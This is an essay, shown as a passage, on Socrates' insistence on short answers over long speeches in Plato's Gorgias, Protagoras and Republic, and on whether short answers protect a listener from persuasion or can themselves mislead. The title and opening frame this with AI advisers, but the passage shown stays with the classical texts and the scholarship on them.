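# Short questions against long speeches: Socrates' rule as a check on persuasive power, from the Gorgias to AI advisers

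## What does Socrates ask for when he asks for short answers?

Short answering (in Greek, *brachylogia*) is a way of arguing in which one person asks a question and waits for the other's brief answer before asking the next. Its opposite is the long speech (*makrologia*), during which the listener cannot stop the speaker to test a step. Socrates, the Athenian philosopher who is the main speaker in most of Plato's dialogues, insists on short answering when he meets men with a reputation for speaking well. The practice seems to protect the weaker party, and anyone who has to judge a more fluent speaker might want to borrow it. But some of the men he questions complain that he uses it to lead them where he likes. Their complaint matters again now that people take advice from AI systems that can argue fluently at any length.

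Most of what Socrates says about the rule is in two of Plato's dialogues, the *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925) and the *Protagoras* (translated by Lamb, 1924). Each is named after a famous visiting teacher whom Socrates questions. Scholars cite both by the page numbers and letters of a Renaissance edition, so 449b refers to the same lines in every translation.

Neither dialogue is a transcript. Socrates, who died in 399 BC, left no writings, and his follower Plato (c. 428–348 BC) had his own opinions about the teachers he portrays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, some scholars take the Socrates of the early dialogues to be a reasonable approximation of the real man. Benjamin Jowett, in the introduction to his translation of the *Protagoras*, pointed out that its characters could not all have met in any one year, and that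 Plato, like other writers of fiction, aimed only at the probable. Jowett still thought the portrait of Protagoras true to life. That portrait is hard to check because almost all of the visiting teachers' own writings are lost.

### Why speaking meant power

In the later fifth century BC, Athens was a democracy, and its citizens settled public business by hearing speeches and voting. In the Assembly they decided on wars, alliances and buildings. In the courts, litigants argued their own cases before juries of several hundred ordinary citizens. A man who could persuade such crowds had power whether or not he held office.

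Travelling teachers, now called the sophists, sold the skill, charging rich young men for an education in *aretē*, excellence or virtue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* traces how the meaning of that word shifted in democratic Athens from the courage and strength of an aristocratic warrior towards the ability to influence fellow citizens by persuasion. Protagoras of Abdera (c. 490–420 BC) was among the earliest of these teachers, and Kahn (1998), in *Sophists*, connects him personally with the statesman Pericles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* dates the life of Gorgias of Leontini, a Greek city in Sicily, from about 485 to about 380 BC. Modern lists usually count him as a sophist, although Plato presents him as a teacher of rhetoric and not of virtue.

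Rhetoric is the art of persuading an audience, above all by speeches in courts and assemblies. At 452d-e, Gorgias says that a man who can persuade judges, councillors and the Assembly will have the doctor and the athletic trainer as his slaves, and that the businessman will end up making money for him. He says he has often persuaded patients of his brother, a doctor, to accept treatment they had refused. He also claims that an orator would beat a doctor if the two competed before an assembly for the post of city physician.

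In the *Protagoras*, Socrates describes the Athenians as less gullible. When the Assembly discusses ships or buildings, it sends for shipwrights and builders and laughs at any amateur who offers advice, however rich or handsome he is. It listens to anyone, smith or shoemaker, only on the running of the city, because the Athenians do not think this is a skill with qualified teachers. The two accounts do not fit together well. In both, though, a good speaker needs no expertise to be heard on justice and policy, the questions on which Protagoras and Gorgias offer to make their pupils influential.

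### The bargain with Gorgias and Polus

The *Gorgias* opens just after Socrates and his friend Chaerephon have missed a display by Gorgias, a showpiece speech delivered to an audience. Irani, in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, thinks there is good reason to believe that Socrates came late on purpose. Callicles, Gorgias's Athenian host, tells the two men what a feast the speech was, and Chaerephon offers to arrange another. Socrates would rather leave the performance for another day and asks whether Gorgias would agree to a discussion, since he wants to find out what Gorgias's art is and what he teaches (447b-c). Callicles sees no difficulty, because Gorgias has just been inviting questions from anyone in the house. Gorgias confirms this and remarks that nobody has asked him anything new for many years.

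Chaerephon begins the questioning, but Polus, a younger teacher of rhetoric and a pupil of Gorgias, offers to answer for his tired master. He handles two easy questions, saying that we would call Gorgias a doctor if he had his brother's skill and a painter if he had that of a certain well-known painter. Then Chaerephon asks what Gorgias' art is. Polus replies that men have discovered many arts by experience, that the best men share in the best of them, and that Gorgias has a share in the finest of all. Socrates objects that Polus was asked what the art is, not what it is like, and has praised it as if someone had attacked it. At 448d he concludes that Polus has practised rhetoric more than discussion.

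The reply that earns this rebuke is three sentences long, fewer than seventy words in Lamb's English translation, yet a moment later Socrates refers to it as the beginning of a long speech. Evidently he objects to talk that goes beyond the question and leaves the questioner with nothing to use, however brief it is.

Polus has neglected what the Greeks called *dialegesthai*, to converse. The word dialectic comes from this verb and means argument by question and answer, and in Plato also the philosopher's method of inquiry. One person asks the questions, and the other grants or refuses each point. At 449b-c, Socrates asks Gorgias to continue in this way, keeping long speeches for another time and answering each question briefly. Gorgias agrees, though he says that some answers need length, and he boasts that nobody can say the same thing in fewer words than he can. Socrates asks him to demonstrate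 this skill. Gorgias then answers "Yes" twice, and Socrates congratulates him on answers that could hardly be shorter.

Gorgias soon stops giving short answers. When Socrates asks about the power of rhetoric, Gorgias gives a long speech in which he describes persuading his brother's patients to accept treatment and compares orators to boxers. If a boxer beats his own father, he says, people should blame the boxer and not his trainer, and the same goes for an orator who misuses rhetoric. Socrates does not complain about the length. He finds in the speech the thesis that a trained orator may use rhetoric unjustly, and treats it as a claim for the answerer to defend and the questioner to try to overturn.

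Socrates then asks for concessions, points that the answerer grants and the questioner can later use as premises. He asks whether an orator must know what is just and unjust, and Gorgias says that a pupil who does not know this will learn it from him. Gorgias agrees that a man who has learned building is a builder and a man who has learned music is a musician. He also agrees that a man who has learned what is just is therefore a just man, and that a just man never wishes to do wrong. It follows that the orator will never wish to do wrong, which contradicts the speech about the boxer. This form of refutation, in which Socrates uses the answerer's own concessions to derive the denial of his thesis, is called the elenchus.

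Polus breaks in angrily and says that Gorgias only made the concession about justice because he was ashamed to refuse it, and that Socrates led him into it. Socrates replies that Polus may take back anything he thinks Gorgias wrongly granted, provided he gives up long speeches (461c-462a). Polus asks whether he is not free to say as much as he likes. Socrates admits that it would be hard on Polus to come to Athens, where speech is freer than anywhere else in Greece, and be the one man who could not enjoy it. But he says it would be just as hard on him if Polus made speeches and refused to answer questions, and he were not free to walk away. He lets Polus choose whether to ask or answer. Polus chooses to ask, and does it so clumsily that Socrates has to supply some of the questions.

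### The quarrel at Callias' house

Gorgias accepts the rule after one polite request, but in the *Protagoras* it nearly ends the conversation. That dialogue takes place at the house of Callias, a rich Athenian who is hosting three sophists, Protagoras, Hippias of Elis and Prodicus of Ceos. Socrates has come with Hippocrates, a young man eager to become Protagoras' pupil. Protagoras has given a long speech on whether anyone can teach virtue, and Socrates has praised it. Socrates then compares other public speakers (329a-b) to books, which can neither answer a question nor ask one, and to bronze vessels, which keep ringing after a knock until someone touches them. He says that Protagoras can make a fine long speech and can also answer briefly when someone questions him.

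Socrates then asks short questions about the parts of virtue, and Protagoras reluctantly makes several concessions. He is thoroughly irritated by the time Socrates asks whether good things are those that profit human beings, and he answers with a small lecture. He says that some things are good only for horses or cattle, that dung is good for a plant's roots but ruins its young shoots, and that oil harms plants and animal hair but helps human hair and skin. The listeners applaud.

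Socrates then says, at 334c-d, that he has a bad memory and forgets the subject if someone talks to him at length. He asks Protagoras to shorten his answers, just as he would raise his voice for a man hard of hearing. Protagoras asks whether his answers are to be shorter than they should be. Socrates says no, and agrees that they should be the right length. Protagoras then asks which of them is to judge what that length is.

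Socrates does not answer this question. He says that Protagoras is known for being able to speak on any subject at length or more briefly than anyone else, and asks him to be brief. Protagoras claims this ability himself, as Gorgias does, so the dispute is about who has to adapt. Protagoras refuses to, saying that he has fought many contests of speech and would never have made his name in Greece if he had argued in whatever way his opponents demanded.

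Socrates gets up to leave, saying that he has an appointment and no ability for long speeches. Callias catches hold of him and begs him to stay. Socrates answers that Callias might as well ask him to keep pace with Criso of Himera, a champion runner. Socrates cannot run fast, but Criso can run slowly, so anyone who wants to see them run together must ask Criso to slow down. Callias thinks it only fair that Protagoras should talk in his own way, as Socrates wants to talk in his.

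Alcibiades, a young aristocrat and a friend of Socrates, denies that the cases are alike. He says that Socrates admits to being worse than Protagoras at long speeches, so Protagoras should either admit to being worse at question and answer or answer the questions without drawing out each reply until most of the listeners forget the point. Alcibiades adds that Socrates is joking when he claims to have a bad memory. Critias asks the company not to take sides but to urge both men to continue. Prodicus, who specializes in distinguishing near-synonyms, wants them to dispute as friends do, not wrangle as enemies do, and tells the audience to listen to both speakers but give more weight to the wiser. Hippias suggests that Socrates relax his demand for extreme brevity, that Protagoras keep his speeches from running too long, and that they choose an umpire to monitor the length.

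The company likes Hippias' idea of an umpire to watch the length of the speeches, but Socrates argues them out of it. He says that an umpire inferior to the speakers would have no business supervising his betters, an equal would do no better than they would themselves, and a superior cannot be found, since nobody is wiser than Protagoras and it would insult him to pretend otherwise. The argument flatters Protagoras but is not very strong, because the umpire would only have to watch the length, and a person can do that without being wiser than the speakers.

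At 338c-e, Socrates proposes that Protagoras ask questions first, for as long as he likes, while Socrates shows him how he thinks an answerer ought to answer. Then they will swap roles, and the whole company will supervise. Everyone agrees, Protagoras very reluctantly. Protagoras asks about a supposed contradiction in a poem by Simonides, and Socrates, who has said he has no gift for long speeches, ends up giving an interpretation of the poem that runs for pages. Jowett took this as proof that Socrates was the real master of both styles. Socrates then offers Protagoras whichever role he prefers. Protagoras will not say, and he goes back to answering only after Alcibiades asks whether this is decent behaviour and nearly everyone present urges him to.

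### The rules

Put together, the two dialogues yield five rules.

- The questioner asks one thing at a time. At 466c of the *Gorgias*, when Polus asks whether orators, like tyrants, kill and banish anyone they please, Socrates protests that this is two questions at once.
- The answerer answers briefly, and answers the question that the other man put.
- The answerer says what he believes. When Protagoras offers at 331c to assume, "if you like", that justice is holy, Socrates refuses, because he wants to test the two of them and not an "if".
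- The answerer may withdraw a concession.
- The two may exchange roles.

Socrates holds to some of these rules more firmly than to others. Two pages after he rejects "if you like", Protagoras is ashamed to say in his own name that a man can be sensible in acting unjustly, and Socrates lets him answer on behalf of the many people who think so. Socrates explains at 333c that he is mainly testing the argument, though the questioner and the answerer may turn out to be tested too. He also makes an exception to the rule about length. After forbidding Polus to make long speeches, he makes one himself, on rhetoric as a kind of flattery, and apologises for it at 465e. He says that when he spoke briefly, Polus could make nothing of the answer and needed a full explanation. He promises to let Polus speak at length too if he cannot use one of Polus' short answers.

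## Why would short questions protect a listener, and are long speeches as bad as Socrates says?

Socrates gives his reasons for preferring short answers in scattered remarks, some of them made in the middle of a quarrel. He says that he forgets what long speakers tell him, that orators are like books, that a crowd can hold a belief without having knowledge, that he wants only one man's vote, and that opposing speeches need judges. Any of these might persuade a listener to insist on short questions, but some are stronger than others, and several support something other than brevity.

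### Forgetting the point

Socrates tells Protagoras at 334c-d that he needs brevity because his own memory is weak. A listener hears a speech only once, at the speaker's pace, and if he has forgotten the beginning, he cannot notice that the end contradicts it. At 336c-d, Alcibiades says that Protagoras' audience forgets too, and accuses Protagoras of exploiting this by talking at length to beat off arguments and avoid giving a reason (Lamb translation, in Plato (1924), *Plato in Twelve Volumes*).

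Socrates does not seem to be as forgetful as he claims. Protagoras' answer about dung and oil, which provokes his complaint, runs to about 240 words in Lamb's English and takes less than two minutes to say. Pettersson (2017), in *Dangerous Voices*, calls the plea of forgetfulness a trick, and points out that almost the whole of the *Protagoras* is one long speech by Socrates, recounting the day's conversation from memory. Forgetfulness may still be a good reason to keep answers short for people with ordinary memories. In the *Gorgias*, Polus misremembers Socrates' long speech on flattery straight after hearing it. He asks whether Socrates takes rhetoric to be flattery. Socrates replies that he called it a branch of flattery, and asks what Polus will do when he is older if he has no memory now (466a).

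Answering short questions also takes memory, though. Between 332a and 332d, Socrates puts seventeen questions to Protagoras, about folly and wisdom, strength and weakness, the beautiful and the ugly, and high and low voices. Each takes a moment to answer, but only Socrates knows which concessions he will need, and he has to stop and go over them with Protagoras before he can argue that wisdom and temperance must be the same thing. The whole chain burdens the answerer's memory even though each question is easy to keep in mind. A summary helps, but the questioner composes it, so the answerer has to trust his choice of what to include.

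### Speakers who cannot answer

When Protagoras finished his speech on virtue, Socrates stayed spellbound for a long time and kept looking at him as though he would say more (328d). He pulled himself together with an effort, then compared public speakers to books and ringing bronze. He is describing two problems, that a fine speech charms listeners out of wanting to test it, and that most speakers could not answer a question even if a listener asked one.

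Pettersson, following the scholar Francisco Gonzalez, thinks the charm and length of this speech keep the audience from noticing that two of its positions do not fit together. On this reading, Protagoras needs to please the democratic Athenians, so he tells a myth in which Zeus gives every human being a share in political virtue. He also needs customers, so he compares virtue to flute-playing, where talent turns up unpredictably, and presents himself as having rather more of it than most. But the two positions may be consistent. Protagoras says that in a city where everyone had to play the flute, even the poor players would be capable compared with people who had never learned (327c), so he could hold that all have some virtue and a few have more. A listener could not tell from the speech alone whether Protagoras would give this answer, but could find out at once by questioning him.

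Later in the dialogue Socrates extends the complaint to poetry. At 347c-348a he compares arguing about poems to the drinking parties of uneducated people, who hire flute-girls because they cannot entertain each other with their own talk. Nobody can ask a poet what he meant, so people who disagree about it cannot settle the question. Socrates has just shown the problem himself with a poem by Simonides. Simonides wrote that he praises everyone who willingly does nothing base, but Socrates attaches "willingly" to the praising, so that the poet ends up agreeing with him that nobody does wrong willingly. Pettersson reports a basic consensus among scholars that Socrates is misreading the poem on purpose, and Lamb's footnote in Plato treats the performance as an imitation of the more literary sophists. Simonides was dead and could not correct him, so the chance to answer protects speakers from distortion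 as well as protecting listeners from charm.

It is less clear that the answers have to be short. Socrates listens to all of Protagoras' great speech, then asks about one point, whether justice, temperance and holiness are parts of virtue or different names for it. He catches Gorgias in a contradiction in the same way, by comparing a long speech with Gorgias' later answers to questions. Neither speech harms Socrates, because the speaker is still there to be questioned.

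Brief remarks can charm listeners too. At 339d-e Protagoras takes about a hundred words to show that Simonides contradicts himself. The listeners applaud loudly, and Socrates feels as though a skilled boxer has hit him. He appeals to Prodicus for help to gain time to think. A reader would already have had that time, and Aristotle, Plato's pupil, later remarked that traps are easier to see at leisure than under questioning. A reader can also turn back the page, so the complaint about memory doesn't apply to books, even though they can't answer questions.

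### Being convinced and being taught

At *Gorgias* 453d-455a, Socrates asks what state a listener is in once a speaker has persuaded him. Gorgias has defined rhetoric as the art that produces persuasion, but he agrees that a teacher of arithmetic also persuades his pupils, about odd and even numbers, so he has to say which kind of persuasion he means. Socrates then separates learning from believing, because there can be false belief but not false knowledge. Persuasion can produce either state, so there are two kinds, one that gives knowledge and one that gives belief without it. Gorgias agrees that rhetoric in courts and assemblies gives belief without knowledge. Socrates adds that an orator could hardly teach so many people such important matters in a short time.

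A few pages later he applies this to Gorgias' boast that an orator would beat a doctor in a contest before the assembly. Gorgias grants that the orator is more convincing only to a crowd, which Socrates takes to mean people who know no medicine. Among people who do know some, the doctor would win. Socrates concludes that when the orator succeeds, an ignorant man is convincing other ignorant people better than an expert can. The orator doesn't need to know the truth about medicine, only a device that makes him seem to them to know more than the doctor (459b-c). Gorgias replies that this is a great convenience, since it saves learning all the other arts.

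Socrates' best explanation of why a listener needs protecting is that persuasion can produce belief without knowledge. A juror who has learned that the accused is innocent and a juror whom a speaker has talked into believing it may feel equally sure. They vote the same way, and neither can tell from his confidence which kind of persuasion has worked on him. The difference appears when someone asks them for their reasons. Socrates relies on a similar test at 465a, where he refuses to call rhetoric an art because its practitioners cannot explain the real nature of what they offer.

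But the distinction doesn't depend on length, since a teacher of arithmetic can lecture for an hour and leave his pupils with knowledge. Socrates names two obstacles to teaching, the size of the audience and the shortness of the time, and short answering makes both worse because it is slow and works on one person at a time. At 455c-d, though, he tells Gorgias that some people in the house may want to become Gorgias' pupils but would be ashamed to press him with questions, and asks him to imagine that they are asking too. One persistent questioner can therefore serve a roomful of shy people, provided that they follow the exchange.

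Answering short questions does not necessarily give the answerer knowledge. Polus grants every step of the argument that doing wrong is worse than suffering it. When Socrates asks whether anyone would prefer to do wrong, Polus replies that he thinks not, "by this argument at least" (475e). At 480e he calls the consequences extraordinary, though he allows that they may agree with what went before. Callicles, who has been listening, asks Chaerephon whether Socrates is joking. Polus has lost his defence of his old opinion without learning what Socrates wanted to teach him. He has gained some protection, because he is at least no longer sure of something he cannot defend.

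### One witness against many

After Polus tries to refute him with a story, Socrates explains why he prefers a single listener. In the story, Archelaus, the ruler of Macedonia, got his uncle and cousin drunk and murdered them, then drowned his seven-year-old brother in a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose (471a-c). Polus implies that nobody could think such a successful criminal wretched. Socrates concedes nothing and replies that Polus is refuting him as people do in the law courts, where one side produces many respected witnesses and the other produces one or none. He says this method is worthless for finding the truth, since a number of respectable false witnesses can defeat a man who is in the right. Polus could call Nicias and his brothers, Aristocrates, or the whole house of Pericles, but Socrates will think he has achieved nothing unless he gets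 Polus himself to testify for him (472b-c).

Polus laughs and tells Socrates to ask anyone present. Socrates answers that he is not a politician. The year before, he had to put a question to the vote in the Council, and people laughed because he did not know the procedure. He says he knows how to take the vote of the man he is talking to, but has nothing to say to the many (474a).

The arrangement has an advantage for the person who casts that single vote. An orator who wins over three hundred jurors can ignore the doubts of the other two hundred. A questioner who needs one particular man to agree must start from something that man already believes, and must stop when he refuses, since nobody can outvote him.

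Even when Socrates asks only for the answerer's own vote, the answerer may assent for bad reasons, such as shame in front of an audience. Callicles says at 482d-e that Polus went wrong when he conceded that doing wrong is fouler, or more shameful, than suffering it, because he was ashamed to say what he really thought. Gorgias had earlier been caught in the same way. Socrates does not deny this, and says at 487a-b that both visitors are wise and friendly to him but too bashful, and that modesty has led each of them to contradict himself in front of a large company on questions of the greatest importance. Yet a few pages earlier he had accepted Polus' vote and declared himself satisfied with it (475e-476a).

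Socrates then says that a witness who is to test a soul must have knowledge, goodwill and frankness. If Callicles agrees with him, he says, no further test will be needed, because Callicles is too wise to concede through ignorance, too bold to concede through shame, and too good a friend to concede in order to deceive him (487e). These conditions are sensible, but Callicles does not meet them. As Irani notes, Socrates complains at 499c that Callicles, whom he had taken for a friend, has deceived him on purpose. So none of the three men Socrates questions in the *Gorgias* turns out to be the witness he wanted.

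### Who decides between two speeches?

The most practical reason comes from the first book of Plato's *Republic*, at 348a-b. Thrasymachus, another of the visiting teachers, has claimed that an unjust life is better than a just one. Socrates asks his friend Glaucon how they should reply. They could make a speech listing the good things about justice, hear a speech in answer, and speak again, but then they would have to count and measure the goods on each side and would need judges to decide between them. If they instead seek their opponent's agreement on each point, they will be both judges and advocates. Glaucon prefers the second way.

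After two opposing speeches, the listener has the hard task of weighing one whole case against the other, even though the speakers may have chosen points that don't answer each other. Short questions and answers break this task into decisions small enough for the speakers to make themselves. But the speakers can act as their own judges only while they keep agreeing. At Callias' house, Socrates rejected a single umpire and had everyone present do the job instead, and he needed them when Protagoras stopped cooperating.

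The arrangement also assumes that either side can safely say no. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, describes a case in which one side could not. In 416 BC the Athenians landed an army on Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral, and sent envoys to demand its submission. The leaders of Melos received the envoys in a small meeting instead of letting them speak to the people. At 5.85 the envoys attribute this to a fear that the people would be taken in by one continuous speech that was attractive and went unchallenged. They then suggest going further by having the Melians also avoid a set speech and reply to each statement they dislike as it comes.

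The Athenian envoys make the case for short answers as well as Socrates could, but they are the stronger party and lost nothing by the offer. The Melians replied that nobody could object to calm discussion, but that the army already on their island was inconsistent with it, and that the Athenians had evidently come as judges in their own cause. The envoys soon ruled out arguments from justice, saying that justice counts only between equals in power, so the Melians had to argue about advantage alone. They objected at every step and still refused to surrender. After a siege, the Athenians killed the grown men they captured and enslaved the women and children. Thucydides composed the exchange himself, so it does not record the actual words. But he saw that the right to stop a speaker at each point protects a person from being deceived, but does nothing for someone whose refusal the other side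 is free to ignore.

### What a long speech can do

Hippias of Elis, who proposed the umpire at Callias' house, loses patience with Socrates in both of the short dialogues named after him. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates has led him by small steps to agree that the truthful man and the liar are the same person, since the man best able to lie about arithmetic is the one who knows it. Hippias protests that Socrates always argues like this, picking out the most awkward part of a subject and arguing over it in little pieces without ever contesting the whole (369b-c). He wants to prove in a speech, with plenty of evidence, that Homer made Achilles a better man than Odysseus. Socrates could give a speech on the other side, and the audience would know which was better. In the *Hippias Major*, which some scholars think Plato did not write, Hippias calls Socrates' arguments the scrapings and shavings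 of speeches and says that a man should aim instead at speeches that can save his life and property in court (304a-b).

Hippias' remark about saving one's property does not help his case much, but his complaint about little pieces does. Whether Achilles is a better man than Odysseus depends on dozens of passages, none of which settles the matter alone. A questioner who takes them one at a time can get the answerer to admit that each proves nothing by itself, and so leave him with no case, even though the passages together may have made a strong one. Short answers suit arguments in which every step follows from the one before, but they are less fair to arguments that rest on accumulated evidence. Hippias' remedy, however, makes the audience the judge again and gives it all the weighing that Socrates wanted to spare it.

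Callicles gives the longest speech against Socrates in the *Gorgias* (482c-486d). He says that the weak invented conventional justice to restrain the strong, and that philosophy is charming in a boy but ridiculous in a grown man, who should be learning how to get on in his city. He warns Socrates that any worthless accuser could have him put to death, because he would stand in court with his mouth open and nothing to say. He also claims that Socrates wins arguments by asking his next question about what is shameful by nature when a man has spoken of what is shameful by convention, and the other way round (482e-483a).

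Whether or not the charge is fair, an answerer limited to brief replies would have had trouble making it, because it concerns how several questions relate and can't be judged until someone sets them side by side. Socrates doesn't complain about the length. He says that if his soul were made of gold, he would be delighted to find one of the stones used to test gold, and that he has found one in Callicles (486d-e). He also has reason to believe that Callicles wishes him well. He once overheard Callicles and three friends agreeing not to go too deeply into philosophy, and Callicles has now given him the same advice he gave them.

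Some readers take this praise as ironic. Irani thinks it is sincere, because Callicles, unlike Polus, has given reasons. His theory of human nature implies that rhetoric is useful, and if Socrates can show what is wrong with it, he will have tested his own way of life against a serious rival. Socrates mocks Callicles often enough in the next few pages that the compliment may be partly ironic. But he also examines the theory at length, which would have been pointless if he thought the speech worthless.

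In Plato's *Sophist*, usually dated much later than the *Gorgias*, a philosopher visiting from Elea takes a calmer view of the choice between long speeches and questions, treating it as one of convenience to the speaker. Socrates asks which he would rather use to explain his subject. The visitor answers at 217c-d that questions are easier if the other person is compliant and gives no trouble, and that otherwise it is better to speak alone. He then agrees to question the young Theaetetus because he is embarrassed to lecture as if he were giving a display. But a compliant answerer is also the least likely to catch a mistake, and the speaker is the one who judges whether he is suitable.

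### Is it the length that matters?

Socrates' own long speeches break his rule if it is taken literally. Irani examines four in the *Gorgias*: the comparison of rhetoric to cookery, the story about souls as leaky jars, the attack on the famous statesmen of Athens, and the closing myth about judgement after death. He argues that the excuse Socrates gave Polus covers all of them. On his reading, Socrates objects to speeches that aim only at conviction and accepts those that aim to teach, whatever their length. Irani thinks Socrates' speeches teach by making his own reasons clear or by helping the people he is talking to see what they are committed to.

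The story of the jars (492e-494a) is Irani's best evidence. Socrates has questioned Callicles for several pages about what he means by a superior man, without getting a stable answer. Then he describes two men. One has sound jars and can rest once they are full, while the other has rotten jars and must refill them day and night. Asked which is happier, Callicles replies that the man with full jars lives like a stone, and that living pleasantly consists in having as much as possible flow in. The story has got him to say what he thinks a good life is, which cross-examination had failed to do, and Socrates can begin to refute it by his usual questions. On Irani's account, Socrates never answers Callicles with a matching speech in praise of philosophy because the listener would then choose whichever speech he happened to like, and the flaws in Callicles' theory would stay hidden. In the *Republic*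 Socrates gives much the same reason for avoiding a contest of speeches.

Renaud's *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias* partly supports this. Socrates first calls rhetoric useless flattery, but later speaks of a true rhetoric that improves the citizens and oddly resembles his own practice of refutation. Renaud adds that the noun "dialectic" does not occur in the *Gorgias*, only the verb for conversing, so Plato had not yet given the two methods there the opposing names that later readers use for them.

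Irani's account of what makes a long speech acceptable is persuasive, but it gives less help to a listener who wants to protect himself. He can tell how long a speech is but not what the speaker is aiming at, and a speaker who wants only to convince will present himself as a teacher. Socrates' apology to Polus is more useful than the principle Irani draws from it, because it contains conditions anyone could check: a short answer had already failed, Polus could question the speech afterwards, and he could speak at length himself if his own short answer failed.

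Irani's principle also fits the *Gorgias*, on which he bases it, better than it fits the quarrel in the *Protagoras*. The lecture on dung and oil is a fair answer to Socrates' question, whether Protagoras meant things that profit no human being or things that profit nothing at all. Its examples make Protagoras' view clearer. Pettersson describes Socrates' claim to be forgetful as an attempt to dismiss this argument. If that is right, Socrates was using the rule about length to avoid an answer that did not suit him.

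Other scholars see less to worry about. Pettersson names Christopher Long, Eugenio Benitez and Julius Stenzel as examples of a common reading, that Plato's main purpose in the *Protagoras* is to show the sophists' rhetoric giving way to Socratic dialectic. Much in the dialogue supports them. Socrates is ready to walk out over the rule, Alcibiades says Socrates' proposal is fairer, and Protagoras admits defeat at the end. Pettersson counts eight long speeches by Socrates and five by everyone else, but these do not refute the reading by themselves. Benitez holds it, and Pettersson credits him with a lucid discussion of the speeches.

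Pettersson's stronger objection is that the questioning goes wrong. At the end, Socrates says that if the discussion had a voice it would laugh at both speakers (361a). They never found out what virtue is before arguing about whether anyone can teach it, and he would like to begin again. Pettersson takes this as Plato's warning that brief questions can hide gaps just as a long speech can, while each agreement makes the inquiry look on track. In the last argument, for instance, Socrates concludes that a coward runs from battle out of ignorance, because he fails to see that fighting will bring more pleasure in the end. No step has shown that it will, and a man who runs away may live to enjoy himself for years. Pettersson also cites the scholar Michael Frede, who places the conversation in an established practice where a skilled questioner could refute any thesis, including one he held himself.

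Some of Pettersson's evidence is weaker than this. He accuses Socrates of calling war honourable in the last argument after calling it bad at 341b, but in the earlier passage Socrates is reporting how Prodicus likes to use a word, and he soon adds that Prodicus was joking. A bad argument also doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Even so, the verdict at 361a is hard to reconcile with the view that question and answer simply triumphs in the *Protagoras*. Socrates more or less follows the rules and is dissatisfied with the result. In the *Republic*, Adeimantus makes a similar complaint on behalf of those who answer, that their small concessions add up to a large error.

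The answerer is not helpless, however, and Protagoras once stops a bad argument partway through. He has agreed that courageous men are bold, that divers and horsemen who know their business are bolder than those who do not, and that men who are bold without knowledge are mad and cannot be courageous. Socrates infers that courage is wisdom. Protagoras replies that by the same reasoning strength would be wisdom, since a man who knows how to wrestle is more powerful than one who does not. Knowledge may make a man bolder, as it makes a wrestler more powerful, but it does not follow that courage is knowledge. Socrates makes no reply and changes the subject (351b). Protagoras was saved by the chance to object before the next question, as defenders of short answering would expect, but his objection took a speech of most of a page (350c–351b).

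## Can someone agree to every step and still be misled?

Protagoras caught the bad inference about courage because he was an expert debater and Socrates had only just drawn it. Most people have less practice, and the mistake may lie many questions back. In Book 6 of the *Republic*, Glaucon's brother Adeimantus speaks for them. Socrates has got Glaucon to agree, one short step at a time, that philosophers love truth, care little for money, do not fear death, learn quickly and remember well. It seems to follow that a city should entrust itself to such people once they are old and educated enough. Adeimantus says that nobody could contradict this, and then describes what it is like to listen to such an argument.

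In Plato's *Republic* (487b-c, in Paul Shorey's 1930–37 translation), Adeimantus tells Socrates that his listeners blame their own inexperience at question and answer. They think each question leads them a little astray, until the small errors add up to a great fall and they contradict what they said at first. Adeimantus compares them to weak draughts players whom an expert shuts in until they have no move left, except that this game is played with words. He adds that this outcome does not affect the truth. Jowett's translation has a stronger claim, that the silenced listeners are in the right all along. Adeimantus needs only the weaker one, because a person with no reply may still have a true opinion, even though a draughts player with no move has lost. Shorey's footnote compares Francis Bacon's later complaint that the syllogism binds our assent but not things.

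As evidence, Adeimantus adds that a listener who cannot answer Socrates in words can still see that most people who stay in philosophy too long become cranks, if not rogues, and that the best of them become useless to their cities.

Socrates agrees with the critics. When Adeimantus asks how useless people could save a city by ruling it, Socrates compares the city to a ship. The shipmaster is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but he is rather deaf, sees badly and knows little about navigation. His sailors quarrel over the helm, though none has learned to steer, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the shipmaster or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They praise the person who is cleverest at getting them control as a navigator, and call the true pilot useless. The philosopher is useless in the same way,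 because the citizens don't want what he knows.

This is a good answer to the charge against philosophers. Adeimantus had set an observed fact against the conclusion, and Socrates shows how both could be true. He treats the fact as something he has to explain, rather than telling Adeimantus that the matter is closed because the steps had been granted. But he does not answer the complaint about method. He never says whether short questions can lead an unpractised person astray by small amounts, or how that person could find out.

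### How Polus loses

The refutation of Polus in the *Gorgias* is a good test of Adeimantus' worry, because modern readers have searched it for a faulty step. Polus thinks that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. Socrates says at 474b that Polus, like everyone else, believes the opposite, and Polus replies that nobody does. In Jowett's translation of Plato, as revised by A. Scholtz, Socrates then needs about twenty-five questions to get him to agree. The argument depends heavily on two Greek words with wide meanings: *kalon*, which covers beautiful, fine and honourable, and *aischron*, which covers ugly and shameful. Apart from repetitions and summaries, Polus grants the following.

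1. Suffering wrong is worse than doing it, but doing it is more shameful. Polus denies that the more shameful thing must also be the worse.
2. People call bodies, colours, shapes, sounds, laws and branches of knowledge fine because these things are useful, or because they give pleasure, or both.
3. People call things shameful for the opposite reasons, because they are painful or bad or both.
4. If one thing is more shameful than another, it must exceed the other in pain, in badness or in both.
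5. Doing wrong must therefore exceed suffering wrong in pain, in badness or in both.
6. People who do wrong are not in more pain than the people they wrong.
7. So doing wrong exceeds suffering it in badness, which means that it is worse.

Polus begins with a sensible distinction between what is shameful and what is bad, but he gives it up when he accepts Socrates' account of what makes things fine, praising him for measuring beauty by pleasure and good. After that, only pain could make doing wrong more shameful without making it worse. Socrates asks whether wrongdoers suffer more pain than their victims, and Polus says that they certainly do not. Guarding against agreeing too readily would not have helped here, because Socrates needs Polus to say no, and no is obviously the true answer.

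Socrates then uses the same account of the fine to argue that punishment benefits the criminal. Just punishment is fine, and what is fine is either pleasant or useful, so a man who is justly punished receives something good (476a-477a). By 480b-481b, Socrates has drawn conclusions far from Polus's original position, though Polus has not rejected any step. A man who has done wrong should hurry to the judge as he would to a doctor, and use rhetoric to accuse himself and his family. If he wants to harm an enemy, he should help the enemy escape punishment and keep the money he stole.

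### Painful to whom?

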